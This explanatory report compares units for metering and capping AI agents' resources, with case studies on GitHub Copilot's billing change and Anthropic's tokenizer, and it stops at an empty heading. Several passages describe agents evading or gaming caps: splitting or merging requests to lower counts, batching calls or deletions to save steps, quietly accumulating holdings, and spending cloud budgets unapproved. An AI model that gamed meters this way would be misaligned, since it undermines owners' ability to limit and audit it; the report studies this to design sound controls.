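# Choosing units of account for metering the resources of AI agents

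## What metering an AI agent means and what a unit must do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order, without a person approving each one. These steps use computing time, electricity and money. Metering an agent means recording how much of a resource it uses or holds, so that someone can limit the amount, charge for it or audit it afterwards. Whoever keeps the record has to choose a unit of account, which is the quantity the record is kept in, and state any cap in the same unit. A cap is a limit at which the agent stops or must ask for more.

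At least six quantities could serve as the unit: tokens, floating-point operations, hours of hardware, dollars, energy and actions. The choice matters because they do not rise and fall together. An agent can stay well under a limit on one while its use of another multiplies.

### Why anyone meters an agent

The most obvious reason to meter an agent is cost. The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* reported that one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told the same reporter that one agent running around the clock uses 700 million tokens a week. By comparison, a student writing an essay with a chatbot might use 10,000.

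Some of that spending happens without a person deciding on it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers. When it notices an anomaly, it rents more machines, starts diagnostic tools and calls paid services on its own initiative, and the company learns the cost only after the budget is gone. Operating systems have long limited programs, but they impose those limits from outside, ignore what the program is for, and kill it only after it has exceeded them. Foster thinks this is too late for agents, because by then they may have spent the money or done something irreversible. He wants enforcement that predicts what a step will use and intervenes beforehand, with budgets in money, time, tokens or risk. A figure that arrives with the monthly invoice can support an audit but can do little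 to stop an agent stuck in a loop, so someone must be able to count the unit, or at least estimate it, while the agent is still running.

Another reason for metering, which concerns power more than waste, is that an agent might build up resources nobody granted it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why one would expect this to matter for any agent, which it defines as something that behaves in a way that promotes particular goals. Pursuing any goal takes resources. Some depend on the goal, such as stock for an agent that runs a vending machine, but every agent needs compute, the capacity to run calculations. An agent with more compute can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and keep more in memory, whereas extra food does little for a person's thinking. Whoever controls an agent's resources therefore has leverage over what it can achieve, and through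 that over what it chooses to do. The argument applies even if the agent fears nothing and does not care about its own existence, as long as it recognises that it will fail without resources.

Arbel and colleagues apply the argument to law. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, whose property a court could seize if the AIs did harm. The same premise supports metering, with two qualifications. First, the leverage extends only to resources that somebody has on record and can withhold, so it does not cover an agent's unrecorded sources of money or compute. Second, deterrence requires a competent agent that plans around possible losses. The prospect of running out will not deter an agent stuck in a loop, although a hard cap will still stop it.

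### The six units

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one step. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) puts a token at about three quarters of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and models with different tokenizers count the same text differently. Many models also write reasoning tokens before they answer, and the user often pays for these without seeing them. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The plural, FLOPs, is used here for an amount of arithmetic, not a speed. A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. Dollars can mean what the agent's owner pays a provider (the company that runs the model) or what the underlying hardware costs to rent, and these amounts can differ greatly. Energy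 is measured in joules or kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. An action count is the number of steps, requests or tool calls an agent makes. A tool call is a request from the model to run an outside program.

These units differ in who can read them. A customer who uses a model over the internet gets a token count from the provider with each answer but cannot observe the hardware. For example, *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) compares methods that each get the same token budget per decision, and it takes every token count from the provider's usage report. The researchers also planned to check that the methods used equal FLOPs to within 3%, but they could not because the provider does not disclose how it runs the model. They note that two methods can use the same number of tokens but different FLOPs if one sends images and the other sends text.

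Energy is likewise hard to measure from outside. It is easy to measure with access to the machine, though the person measuring still has choices to make. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), a study of software-writing agents, reads the chip's energy counter at the start and end of each model call and subtracts the energy the chip would have used while idle. A GPU-hour includes idle time, so the two measures can differ for an agent that reserves a chip and leaves it waiting. Actions are the only unit that the agent's owner can usually count without the provider's help, because the tools run on the owner's side or through the owner's accounts.

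### Consumption and holdings

Consumption is an amount over a period, such as the tokens an agent wrote today. Holdings are an amount at a moment, such as the balance in its wallet, the chips it has reserved or the permissions on its account. Tokens, FLOPs, energy and actions measure only consumption, while dollars can measure either. GPU-hours combine the two, because they count how many chips an agent holds and for how long.

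A cap on an agent's consumption can leave its holdings free to grow. Suppose an agent may spend $50 a day, and that each day it spends $40 and earns $60 into an account it controls. It never exceeds the cap, yet after thirty days it has gained $600. Foster notes that an agent may keep its memory and wait for an opportunity without using any processor time. A consumption meter would then read zero, although the agent could still use everything it holds.

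*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling AI models' output the way utilities sell electricity, and its tariff makes a similar distinction. Customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, and pay separately for what they consume. Electrical capacity converts directly into consumption, since a kilowatt sustained for an hour is a kilowatt-hour. Token capacity has no such fixed conversion, because the amount of computing behind a guaranteed 100 tokens a second depends on which model is answering and under what conditions.

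Some holdings have no natural quantity. Arbel and colleagues count rights as resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, permission to use a trademark, and access to investments that the law reserves for accredited investors. None of the six units covers these, so knowing what an agent holds requires an inventory as well as a number.

### Three tests for a unit

The first test of a unit is whether it resists gaming. Gaming means changing the recorded number without a corresponding change in what it is meant to measure. Some parties want to raise the number and others want to lower it.

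An agent under a cap benefits from a low count, so it might split or merge requests to make the same work register as less. Aun and colleagues show that if a meter's count for every request is within a fraction ε of the true resource use, such repackaging can lower the count by at most 2ε/(1+ε) when it saves no real resources. This limit is about 18% for a meter with a 10% error and 40% for one with a 25% error. The guarantee is weaker in practice because their accuracy classes require the error bound to hold in only 95% of cases, and an agent that learns where the other 5% lie can lower its count further. The guarantee also doesn't cover work that the agent moves somewhere the meter does not measure.

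A provider that bills by the count earns more when the count is higher, and it usually does the counting itself. Aun and colleagues cite earlier work in which clients found it hard to detect when a provider had inflated token numbers or substituted another model for the one they had paid for.

People whose employers judge them by usage also gain standing from a high count. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, some staff then had agents carry out unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon's official position was that the numbers did not count in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them anyway. By July 2026,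 ABC News described the practice as declining as the bills came in. The tokens were really used, so the count was correct as a record of resources, but it failed as a measure of the useful work the leaderboards were supposed to encourage. A unit can thus pass the test for one purpose and fail it for another. Likewise, a safeguard against manipulation by one party may not stop another. For instance, an agent cannot easily edit a token count kept by the provider, but the provider still can.

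The second test is comparability, meaning that one unit stands for the same amount of resource across dates, models and machines. Tokens do poorly here. Aun and colleagues ran the same sentences through 16 tokenizers and found that Tamil text took 7.65 times as many tokens as its English equivalent under the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, but 1.47 times as many under that of Google's Gemma 3. For program code, token counts differed between tokenizers by a factor of at most 1.21. FLOPs do better, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) recommends them as a measure that does not depend on the hardware, with GPU-hours as the practical measure of cost and time. But a FLOP doesn't always stand for the same amount of resource either, because chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations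 per second as 16-bit ones.

The third test is whether the unit registers resources that the agent can convert into other resources. An agent can buy GPU time with money, and it can sell GPU time or use it to earn money. Suppose an agent gains access to a chip and uses it for an hour to run a program other than its language model. A token meter records nothing, because the language model wrote no extra text. A GPU-hour meter records one hour if it covers that chip. Dollars can measure the widest range of resources because so many things have a price, but a dollar meter that tracks only outgoing payments will not record a chip that the agent obtained for free.

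### One task in six units

A small calculation shows how the units are related, and how loosely. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters writes 1 million tokens during a task. Parameters are the numbers a model learned in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Each active parameter takes about 2 FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition, so the task takes 2 × 50 billion × 1 million = 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A chip running at 20% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second does this in 500 seconds, or 0.14 GPU-hours. The other quantities follow by multiplication, except the provider's price, which is an assumption, and the number of actions.

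| Unit | Amount for the task | Assumption | What can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million written | none | tokenizer, language of the text |
| FLOPs | 10¹⁷ | 50 billion active parameters | choice of model |
| GPU-hours | 0.14 | peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, 20% used | chip, utilisation, number of requests served together |
| Dollars of hardware rent | $0.35 | $2.50 per GPU-hour | rental market |
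| Dollars at the provider's price | $15 | $15 per million tokens | price list |
| Energy | 350 kJ, about 0.1 kWh | 700 watts | chip, equipment included in the figure |
| Actions | 400 tool calls | stipulated | how the agent divides its work |

Converting tokens to FLOPs depends on the model, and outsiders do not know the parameter counts of many commercial models. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, follows the same chain for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It relies on a guess of 100 to 400 billion total parameters and a second guess about the share that is active. That share varies a good deal between models. DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the figures, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

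The number of GPU-hours needed for a given number of FLOPs depends on utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* cites 38 to 43% for the training of Llama 3.1 on H100 chips. Epoch AI assumes about 10% for models in everyday service, because the chips then spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10%, the task in the table takes 0.28 GPU-hours and the rent doubles, although the tokens and FLOPs stay the same. The cost also depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running the same model at $0.59 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.082 on Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system, at the same speed for the user.

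The resources needed to write a token also depend heavily on other customers' requests. The chip must read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory to write a token, but one read can serve a whole batch of requests. Each request then adds only a read of its own stored context. Aun and colleagues give the memory read per token as W/n + K, where W is the size of the weights in bytes, n is the number of requests in the batch and K is the size of the stored context. They calculate that, on one card, this amount falls by a factor of 22.5 as the batch grows from 1 request to 70.

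Aun and colleagues prove that no count made request by request can have three properties at once: the counts add up, one customer's count does not depend on other customers' traffic, and the total exactly matches the cost. Take n identical requests that each produce T tokens. Served together, they cost T(W + nK). Served one at a time, they cost nT(W + K), which is more whenever n is greater than 1. A count with the first two properties gives both workloads the same total, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. For capping an agent, exactness seems the best property to give up, because nobody can plan a budget in a unit that depends on other customers' traffic, and a cap is hard to apply if the counts do not add up. But the error can be large. In a simulation with five customers, Aun and colleagues divided each customer's share of the bill by its share of GPU time. Under plain token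 counting, this ratio was 7.36 times higher for the most overcharged customer than for the least. Under the models' catalogue prices, it was still 5.05 times higher.

A task's hardware cost depends on chip rent, which changes with the market. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. At $4.50 an hour, the hardware for the task costs $0.63 instead of $0.35. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents rose during 2026, even for the six-year-old A100.

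The table's two dollar figures differ by a factor of 43. The exact factor comes from the assumptions, but a wide gap is realistic. Epoch AI calculated that a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost 22 cents in rent on fully used chips, while providers charged $3.50 on average. It took this as a sign that the chips run far below their peak. A provider's price also has to cover its other costs and any profit. The same $15 cap can therefore allow very different amounts of computing, depending on whether the agent pays a provider by the token or rents a chip and runs an open model itself.

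The energy figure covers the chip alone. Epoch AI allows up to 1,500 watts per chip once servers and the building are included, and assumes an average draw of 70% of that, which would raise the task from 350 to 525 kJ. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts accelerators at 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, which leads to a similar or somewhat larger correction. As one check on the sketch, Aun and colleagues measured 0.242 joules per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on a workstation card, about four times the 0.056 joules the sketch's formula gives for a model of that size. The gap is perhaps unsurprising, because the cards are different and the formula ignores the time spent on memory.

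The number of tool calls (400) cannot be calculated from the other rows. Another agent could write the same million tokens while making 40 calls or 4,000, and a single call can read one line of a file or start a job that occupies a hundred chips.

The sketch leaves out the host machines around the chip, the tokens the model reads, and attention, the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. For agents, the most serious omission may be the tokens read. If the model reread an average of 20,000 tokens of earlier work in each of the 400 calls, it would read 8 million tokens to write 1 million. Providers can reduce this processing by storing and reusing some of the results. Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o query with a 500-token answer uses 0.3 watt-hours when the question is short, about 2.5 with an input of 10,000 tokens, and almost 40 with an input of 100,000.

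Real accounts can mix several units and leave some amounts uncertain. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a study that tested language models, reports its own footprint as about 130 GPU-hours, 55 million tokens and between 15 and 68 kWh. Most of the uncertainty comes from calls to commercial models, whose energy use the researchers could not measure from outside.

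## Counting actions: GitHub Copilot's change from requests to credits

Until 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, billed for its coding assistant, Copilot, by counting requests. Copilot began as a helper inside a programmer's editor and grew into an agent that could work through a whole project for hours. As Copilot changed, the number of requests stopped reflecting how much customers used.

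### The premium request

Copilot's unit was the premium request. According to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, each interaction with a model counted as one unit, multiplied by a factor that depended on the model. Ten prompts to a model with a factor of 1 and two prompts to a model with a factor of 3 came to 16 units. GitHub began enforcing monthly allowances on 18 June 2025 (GitHub, 2025), but paying customers who ran out could still use GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which did not draw on the allowance. The cap therefore limited access to the better models but did not by itself stop an agent from working.

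A customer could check this bill by counting prompts and looking up the factors, but the bill didn't depend on how long the model worked on each prompt. GitHub (2026) gave this as the reason when it announced in April that it would drop the unit on 1 June. A quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub was absorbing much of the rising cost of running the models.

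GitHub had described the problem a week earlier, when it paused new sign-ups for several of its individual plans. It wrote that it had become common for a handful of requests to cost more than the price of the customer's plan, which was $10 a month for the basic paid version. The expensive requests were those in which an agent worked through a long series of steps or several agents worked on parts of a job at once. These customers were using Copilot as GitHub had designed it, but anyone who understood the billing could save requests by putting more work into each one. As a stopgap, GitHub had added a second meter, with session and weekly limits that depended on tokens and on the model's factor. A customer could have requests left and still reach one of these limits.

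### AI Credits

On monthly plans, GitHub AI Credits replaced the premium request. A credit is worth $0.01, so it is a unit of money, and tokens are counted to work out the price. For each interaction, GitHub multiplies the number of tokens by the model's listed price, with separate rates for input (text the model reads), output (text it writes) and cached tokens (input stored from an earlier step for reuse). Jacobs, in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, gives a price of about $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1.25 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. At those rates, a 10,000-token answer costs about 30 credits from the first model and 1.25 from the second, before the charge for input.

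GitHub also ended the fallback to a cheaper model. An organisation that uses up its credits can pay for more or stop, and its administrators can set budgets for individual users. A credit cap can therefore halt an agent's work, which the request allowance did not do. Code completions are still free and unmetered on paid plans.

Many users expected to pay much more. Tech Times' *GitHub Copilot Billing Switches to Token Costs Today* (2026) reported that some developers projected their monthly costs would rise from $29 to $750, or from $50 to $3,000, though GitHub had not confirmed these figures. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes* quotes an FAQ in which GitHub had warned of an increase for heavy users of agents.

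After the switch, one user reported in *I Burned Through 81% of My AI Credits in One Day* (2026) using 81% of a month's credits in a single day, having barely got through the old allowance in a full month. The plan included 1,500 credits, so the day's work used 1,215 credits and cost $12.15. Jacobs collected other users' reports of 15 credits for a routine query, 94 for a prompt asking for a Minesweeper game, 171 for one complex prompt and 5,000 for a couple of changes to a code base. Another developer used only 161 credits in a productive day by asking for small, specific changes.

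These accounts are evidence of how much the cost of a single request can vary. The Minesweeper prompt, which cost 94 cents in credits, went to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Haiku 4.5 has a factor of 0.33 in the table that GitHub still publishes for customers on annual plans. The prompt would have used a third of a request there, the same as asking Haiku what one line of code does. The accounts can't show how much the average bill rose, because people with alarming bills are the most likely to post about them and none of these users ran the same work under both systems.

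### Deciding what counts as one action

Researchers who limit an agent's actions have to decide where one action ends and the next begins. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives agents six problems at a time and a single budget of actions for all six. A command counts against the budget only if it does computation that helps to solve or check a problem, such as running a program, compiling one or searching through text. Reading a file, keeping notes on which problem is active and writing down the final answer don't count. A command that fails still uses one unit. Once the budget runs out, the agent can record answers it already has but can't compute anything further.

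Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web, and capped the number of calls to each tool separately. They preferred tool calls to tokens partly because calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather. They also thought that setting an accurate token budget in advance was often impractical for a task with many steps.

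A third study, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), tried several units in the same setting. Its agents ran errands in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, by writing code that calls the apps' APIs (the sets of commands through which one program uses another). Some agents had a budget of steps (turns of the model), and others had a budget of API calls or tokens.

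| Unit | What costs one unit | What is free | What can grow inside one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium request (GitHub) | one interaction, before the model's factor | code completions | length of the session, number of agents |
| Counted action (Wang and colleagues) | one command that computes | file reading, notes, final answers, the model's own reasoning | the program that the command runs |
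| Step (Lamb and colleagues) | one turn of the model | reasoning within the turn | number of API calls |
| API call (Lamb and colleagues) | one executed call, including a look at the documentation | reasoning, ordinary code | what the call does |
| Tool call (Liu and colleagues) | one search or one page visit, each with its own cap | reasoning | length of the page |

Every row in the table leaves something uncounted that can grow. In R³-Bench, a command uses one unit however many operations it contains. Writing a program uses no units, so an agent can write one that tries a million candidate answers and run it for one unit, provided it finishes within the time limit.

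Actions are not equivalent across models either. Wang and colleagues found that models differ in how many actions they normally take, so they set each model's budget at 20% or 80% of the average number it took without a limit. On programming problems, the 80% budget was 10 actions for GPT-5.5 and 32 for Tencent's Hy-3. A single limit would have constrained some models much more than others.

### Where the work goes under an action cap

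A tight cap on actions should make little difference to an agent's results if the agent can do the same work in a way the meter doesn't count. Some of Wang and colleagues' scores fit this prediction. On mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 4.46 problems out of six with a budget of one counted action, and 4.85 with a budget of six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 4.48 with either two actions or eight. The cap probably made little difference because these models can do much of the mathematics in their own text, which the action budget does not cover. It mattered more in programming, because a solution often needs compiling and testing. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 4.52 problems with 16 actions but only 2.24 with four. The scores alone do not show whether the agents wrote more text when they had fewer actions.

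Lamb and colleagues come closer to measuring such a shift. They trained agents using two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each agent learned to manage one type of budget, and they told it the total at the start and the remainder after every turn. For the larger model, the training budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps, 10 to 29 API calls, or 896 to 3,904 tokens.

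The researchers compared ten rewards that took the budget into account with one that depended only on completing the task. The simplest of the ten gave the agent 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else. Averaged over all budgets, its success rate was 3.33 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. A more elaborate reward, which penalized the agent for how often and how far it exceeded the budget, had the smallest average gap, 2.92 points. A method that cut the agent off at the limit during training had a larger gap of 7.56 points. One reason may be that the agent never learned from what it would have done past the limit.

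Training helped a good deal. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, although it could read its remaining budget at every turn. But no reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an outside cutoff.

A step can contain several API calls, so an agent can save steps by batching its calls. The agent whose reward ignored the budget averaged about one call per step. With three of the budget-based rewards, agents averaged around 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. If an agent used every available step at these rates, cutting its budget from 32 steps to 10 would reduce its steps by 69% but its API calls by only about 60%.

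The study measures a shift from a capped quantity to an uncapped one, but the evidence is limited. The averages cover only the runs that ended within budget. Every agent had instructions to batch its calls, so none discovered this tactic on its own. Even the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls per step on a budget of 15, compared with 1.63 to 1.76 for the three trained agents. The figures also count API calls, not tokens, so they do not show whether agents reasoned at greater length when steps were scarce. Reasoning does not count against a step budget, up to an allowance of 768 tokens for the larger model.

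Batching saves computing because the model takes fewer turns and does some less rereading of its earlier work. It becomes gaming if the step cap is meant to limit the calls themselves. When Lamb and colleagues charged for each API call separately, batching saved none of the budget. Agents under those budgets made many more calls on harder tasks but changed their use comparatively little when the allowance changed, which suggests that calls are harder to reduce than steps.

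Even a cap on individual calls does not fix their cost. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent limited to 10 calls per tool made 8.47 calls per question and cost 5.2 cents. With the same cap and a running display of the remaining budget, the agent made 9.57 calls and cost 6.8 cents, an increase of 13% in calls and 31% in cost. Page visits nearly doubled, which may explain why cost rose faster than the number of calls, since the model has to read the pages it opens. Accuracy also rose, from 10.3% to 12.8%.

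### Counting effects on the world

The best argument for counting actions is that the computing an action takes is a poor guide to its consequences. An agent may need only a few dozen tokens to make a payment, send a message or delete a file, however serious the result. Suppose one agent uses a million tokens to think about a problem, and another uses a million to send 10,000 emails of 100 tokens each. A token meter gives both the same total, and measuring energy or FLOPs would hardly distinguish them better, but a cap of five emails a day would restrict only the second agent. The cap also keeps its meaning when the owner switches to a model with a different tokenizer or when prices fall, whereas a fixed spending limit on computing allows more emails when prices fall.

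For this purpose, the owner has to count actions where they take effect. Lamb and colleagues describe an agent in training that had two of its 15 steps left, noted that it could "batch multiple delete calls in one step", and then combined several operations in one block of code. This was an efficient way to save turns, and the step cap worked as intended, but the cap would have failed as a limit on deletions. A meter at the tool, which counts each call as it executes, would have recorded every deletion. Counting calls is sometimes still too coarse. One call can send a message to a mailing list with thousands of members, in which case the meter would have to count recipients.

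R³-Bench has the opposite priority. It meters computation but not the writing of final answers, although the graders look only at those answers. That suits a test of how well a model allocates effort, but an owner who copied the rules to limit an agent's effects would be metering the wrong part of its behaviour.

Action counts can also record some conversions of resources. If renting a server or opening an account is a counted action, the meter records it when it happens. The count still leaves out what the agent holds and anything a program on that server does outside the counted tools.

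Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, is due to start billing by the number of automation steps and resolved requests in December 2026. If the software divides the same job into more steps, the first count rises but the second does not. Resolved requests are also closer to what a customer wants to buy. However, somebody has to decide when a request counts as resolved, and a seller who earns money on each resolution would gain from a generous definition.

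### Whether weights repair the count

A provider can give larger actions more weight. GitHub's factors did this, and they still apply to customers on annual plans until those plans end. The factors in GitHub's *Model multipliers for annual plans* range from 0.33 for several small models to 57 for GPT-5.5, and a code review counts as 13 requests.

GitHub raised many of these weights on 1 June. According to devtake, a small technology blog whose new figures match GitHub's table, the weight for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3 to 27 and that for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 1 to 9, so a prompt to either model counted for nine times as much as it had the day before. Notebookcheck reported that annual subscribers were using up their quotas as much as four times faster, and complained that they had received no warning. GitHub had said in its April announcement that the weights would rise, but the episode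 shows that customers can't rely much on a unit whose weights the provider can change.

The new weights also don't fix the original problem, because they depend only on the model. A one-line question to Claude Opus 4.6 counts as 27 requests, and so does a prompt that starts hours of work. If the two prompts for which users reported 15 and 171 credits had gone to the same model, a fixed weight of 93, halfway between them, would have charged the first user about six times too much and the second just over half the true cost. Raising the weight can cover the provider's average loss, but it makes people with short questions pay for other people's long sessions. It also gives everyone more reason to bundle work into a single prompt.

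To remove this error, GitHub would have to weight each request by the computing it took, which it knows only afterwards, from the tokens. Weighting requests this way amounts to billing by tokens, so the reply leads more or less to AI Credits.

Weights work better when the size of an action is known before the agent carries it out. For example, if a payment's weight is proportional to its amount, ten payments of $100 count the same as one of $1,000, and the agent gains nothing by splitting or merging them. With a flat weight per payment, the agent could stay under the cap by making one large payment instead of several small ones. Messages and deletions have no such amount, so the owner has to judge how serious each kind of action is.

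A single weighted total also lets an agent trade one kind of action for another. Suppose a search uses 1 point, a payment uses 50, and the agent has 100 points a day. The owner may have had 100 searches in mind, but the agent could make two payments instead. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving each tool its own limit during a run, so the agent can't exchange unused searches for extra page visits. They add the price of tool calls to the price of tokens only to compare costs after a run. An owner could likewise allow 100 searches and one payment without deciding how many searches a payment is worth. Separate limits do leave some of the allowance unused, since the agent in Liu and colleagues' experiments has to stop as soon as any one of its budgets runs out.

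## Counting tokens: the new tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7

GitHub calculates its credits from token counts, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer of the model that processes it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer and an unchanged price per token. The release shows how a change in the amount of text per token affects bills and caps.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

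A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer converts text into numbers using a vocabulary, which is a fixed list of numbered text pieces called tokens. A common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of writing, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, often 100,000 pieces or more. For example, "l" and "o" may be joined into "lo", and later "lo" and "w" into "low". Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words take several.

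The vocabulary therefore reflects the sample. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”* (2026), describes an OpenAI vocabulary with a token for "davidjl", apparently because a Reddit user whose name began that way had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. An everyday word may need several tokens if its language is rare in the sample.

The builder also chooses the size of the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so the model takes fewer steps, but it has more tokens to learn and to choose among at each step. Shorter tokens can help with tasks that depend on individual letters or digits. No choice is best for every purpose, so a company may well change its tokenizer when it trains a new model.

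### The change and its measurements

Anthropic priced Opus 4.7 the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It said the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text, but could turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. It also warned that Opus 4.7 reasons for longer at higher effort settings, especially late in an agent's work. Anthropic still found the overall effect on token use favourable on an internal coding test, and advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

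Simon Willison, a software developer, ran Opus 4.7's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) through both the new and old tokenizers. He counted 7,335 tokens with the new one and 5,039 with the old (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*), a ratio of 1.46, which is above Anthropic's range. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was only 1.08. The developer Abhishek Ray found an average ratio of 1.325 on real Claude Code content and 1.47 on technical documentation, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. The article also cites a website where users had submitted 483 comparisons, with an average increase of 37.4%.

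The type of content is a poor guide to the ratio. Ray found that code grew more than prose, but the opposite holds for the documents that Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted two months later:

| Document | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 |
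| The same, Simplified Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 |
| 4,279 lines of Python code | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 |

Bills rose less than token counts. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed more than a million requests from users who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers' models. OpenRouter keeps its own count of each text alongside the provider's, so Summerville could compare the cost of equal amounts of text. For prompts above 2,000 tokens, the cost rose by 12 to 27%. For shorter prompts, it fell by 1.6% because the median answer shrank from 302 tokens to 114.

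Caching explains much of the gap between tokens and cost. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price to read text it had already stored. In prompts above 128,000 tokens, 93% of the additional tokens were charged at this lower rate.

*The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, by Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of software teams, estimates that the average cost rose by 17% across 17,000 Claude Code users who switched. The estimate adjusts for the amount and kind of work each person did. This method would capture a saving if Opus 4.7 finished jobs in fewer steps, whereas OpenRouter's cost per unit of text would not. Both samples consist of people who switched, so they may leave out customers who went back to Opus 4.6 because of higher bills.

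### The effect on a cap

Suppose an owner limits an agent to 1 million tokens per job. At a ratio of 1.35, those tokens hold as much text as about 741,000 did before (1,000,000 ÷ 1.35). An agent that used to finish a job in 800,000 tokens now needs 1.08 million for the same job, so it reaches the cap before it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 1 million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the new tokenizer and held about 750,000 with the old. That ratio is also 1.35, the top of the range in the announcement.

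The new tokenizer tightened caps on total tokens more than the rise in costs would suggest. In OpenRouter's data, the token count for a given amount of text rose by 32 to 45%, while costs rose by at most 27%. Stored text is billed at a discount, but a cap that weights every token equally counts it in full.

An owner can correct for the new tokenizer by using Anthropic's counting service to count a sample of the agent's past text under both the old and new models, then multiplying the cap by the ratio of the new count to the old. The sample has to come from the agent's own text because the ratio varies by language. If an owner multiplied a cap by 1.42 to suit English text, an agent working in Chinese could handle about 40% more text than before. The ratio also doesn't account for any extra reasoning by the new model.

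According to the investor Tunguz, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic had raised its rate limits "to make up for it". Anthropic could raise its own limits, but the caps in customers' software stayed the same. A provider that designs the tokenizer can change how much text a dollar buys without misreporting tokens or changing its listed prices, whatever its reasons for the new design.

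### Later models

Anthropic kept the new tokenizer. Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, produced token counts within six of Opus 4.7's on each of Willison's four documents. The documentation for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7 as the current one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that moving from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 mostly requires changing the model's name, and it mentions no new tokenizer for that move.

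The older unit remained in use alongside the new one. Anthropic says its small model Haiku 4.5 can take in 200,000 tokens at once, or about 150,000 words, which is the old ratio of words to tokens. If an Opus 5 agent hands subtasks to Haiku 4.5, an owner who adds up their tokens is adding two different units.

Prices have since fallen, but CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, points out that the larger token count can cancel a price cut. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, 20% less than Opus 4.6. But at a ratio of 1.35, text that cost $5 to send to Opus 4.6 costs $5.40 to send to Opus 5.5. The newer model is cheaper only for text whose token count grew by less than 25%.

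Tokenizers do not change with every release. Willison relays an experiment in which William Liu ran the same test texts through seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, and got a total of 44,794 tokens for each. OpenAI had not confirmed that GPT-6 kept the earlier tokenizer, so customers could find out only by testing.

### Differences between tokens

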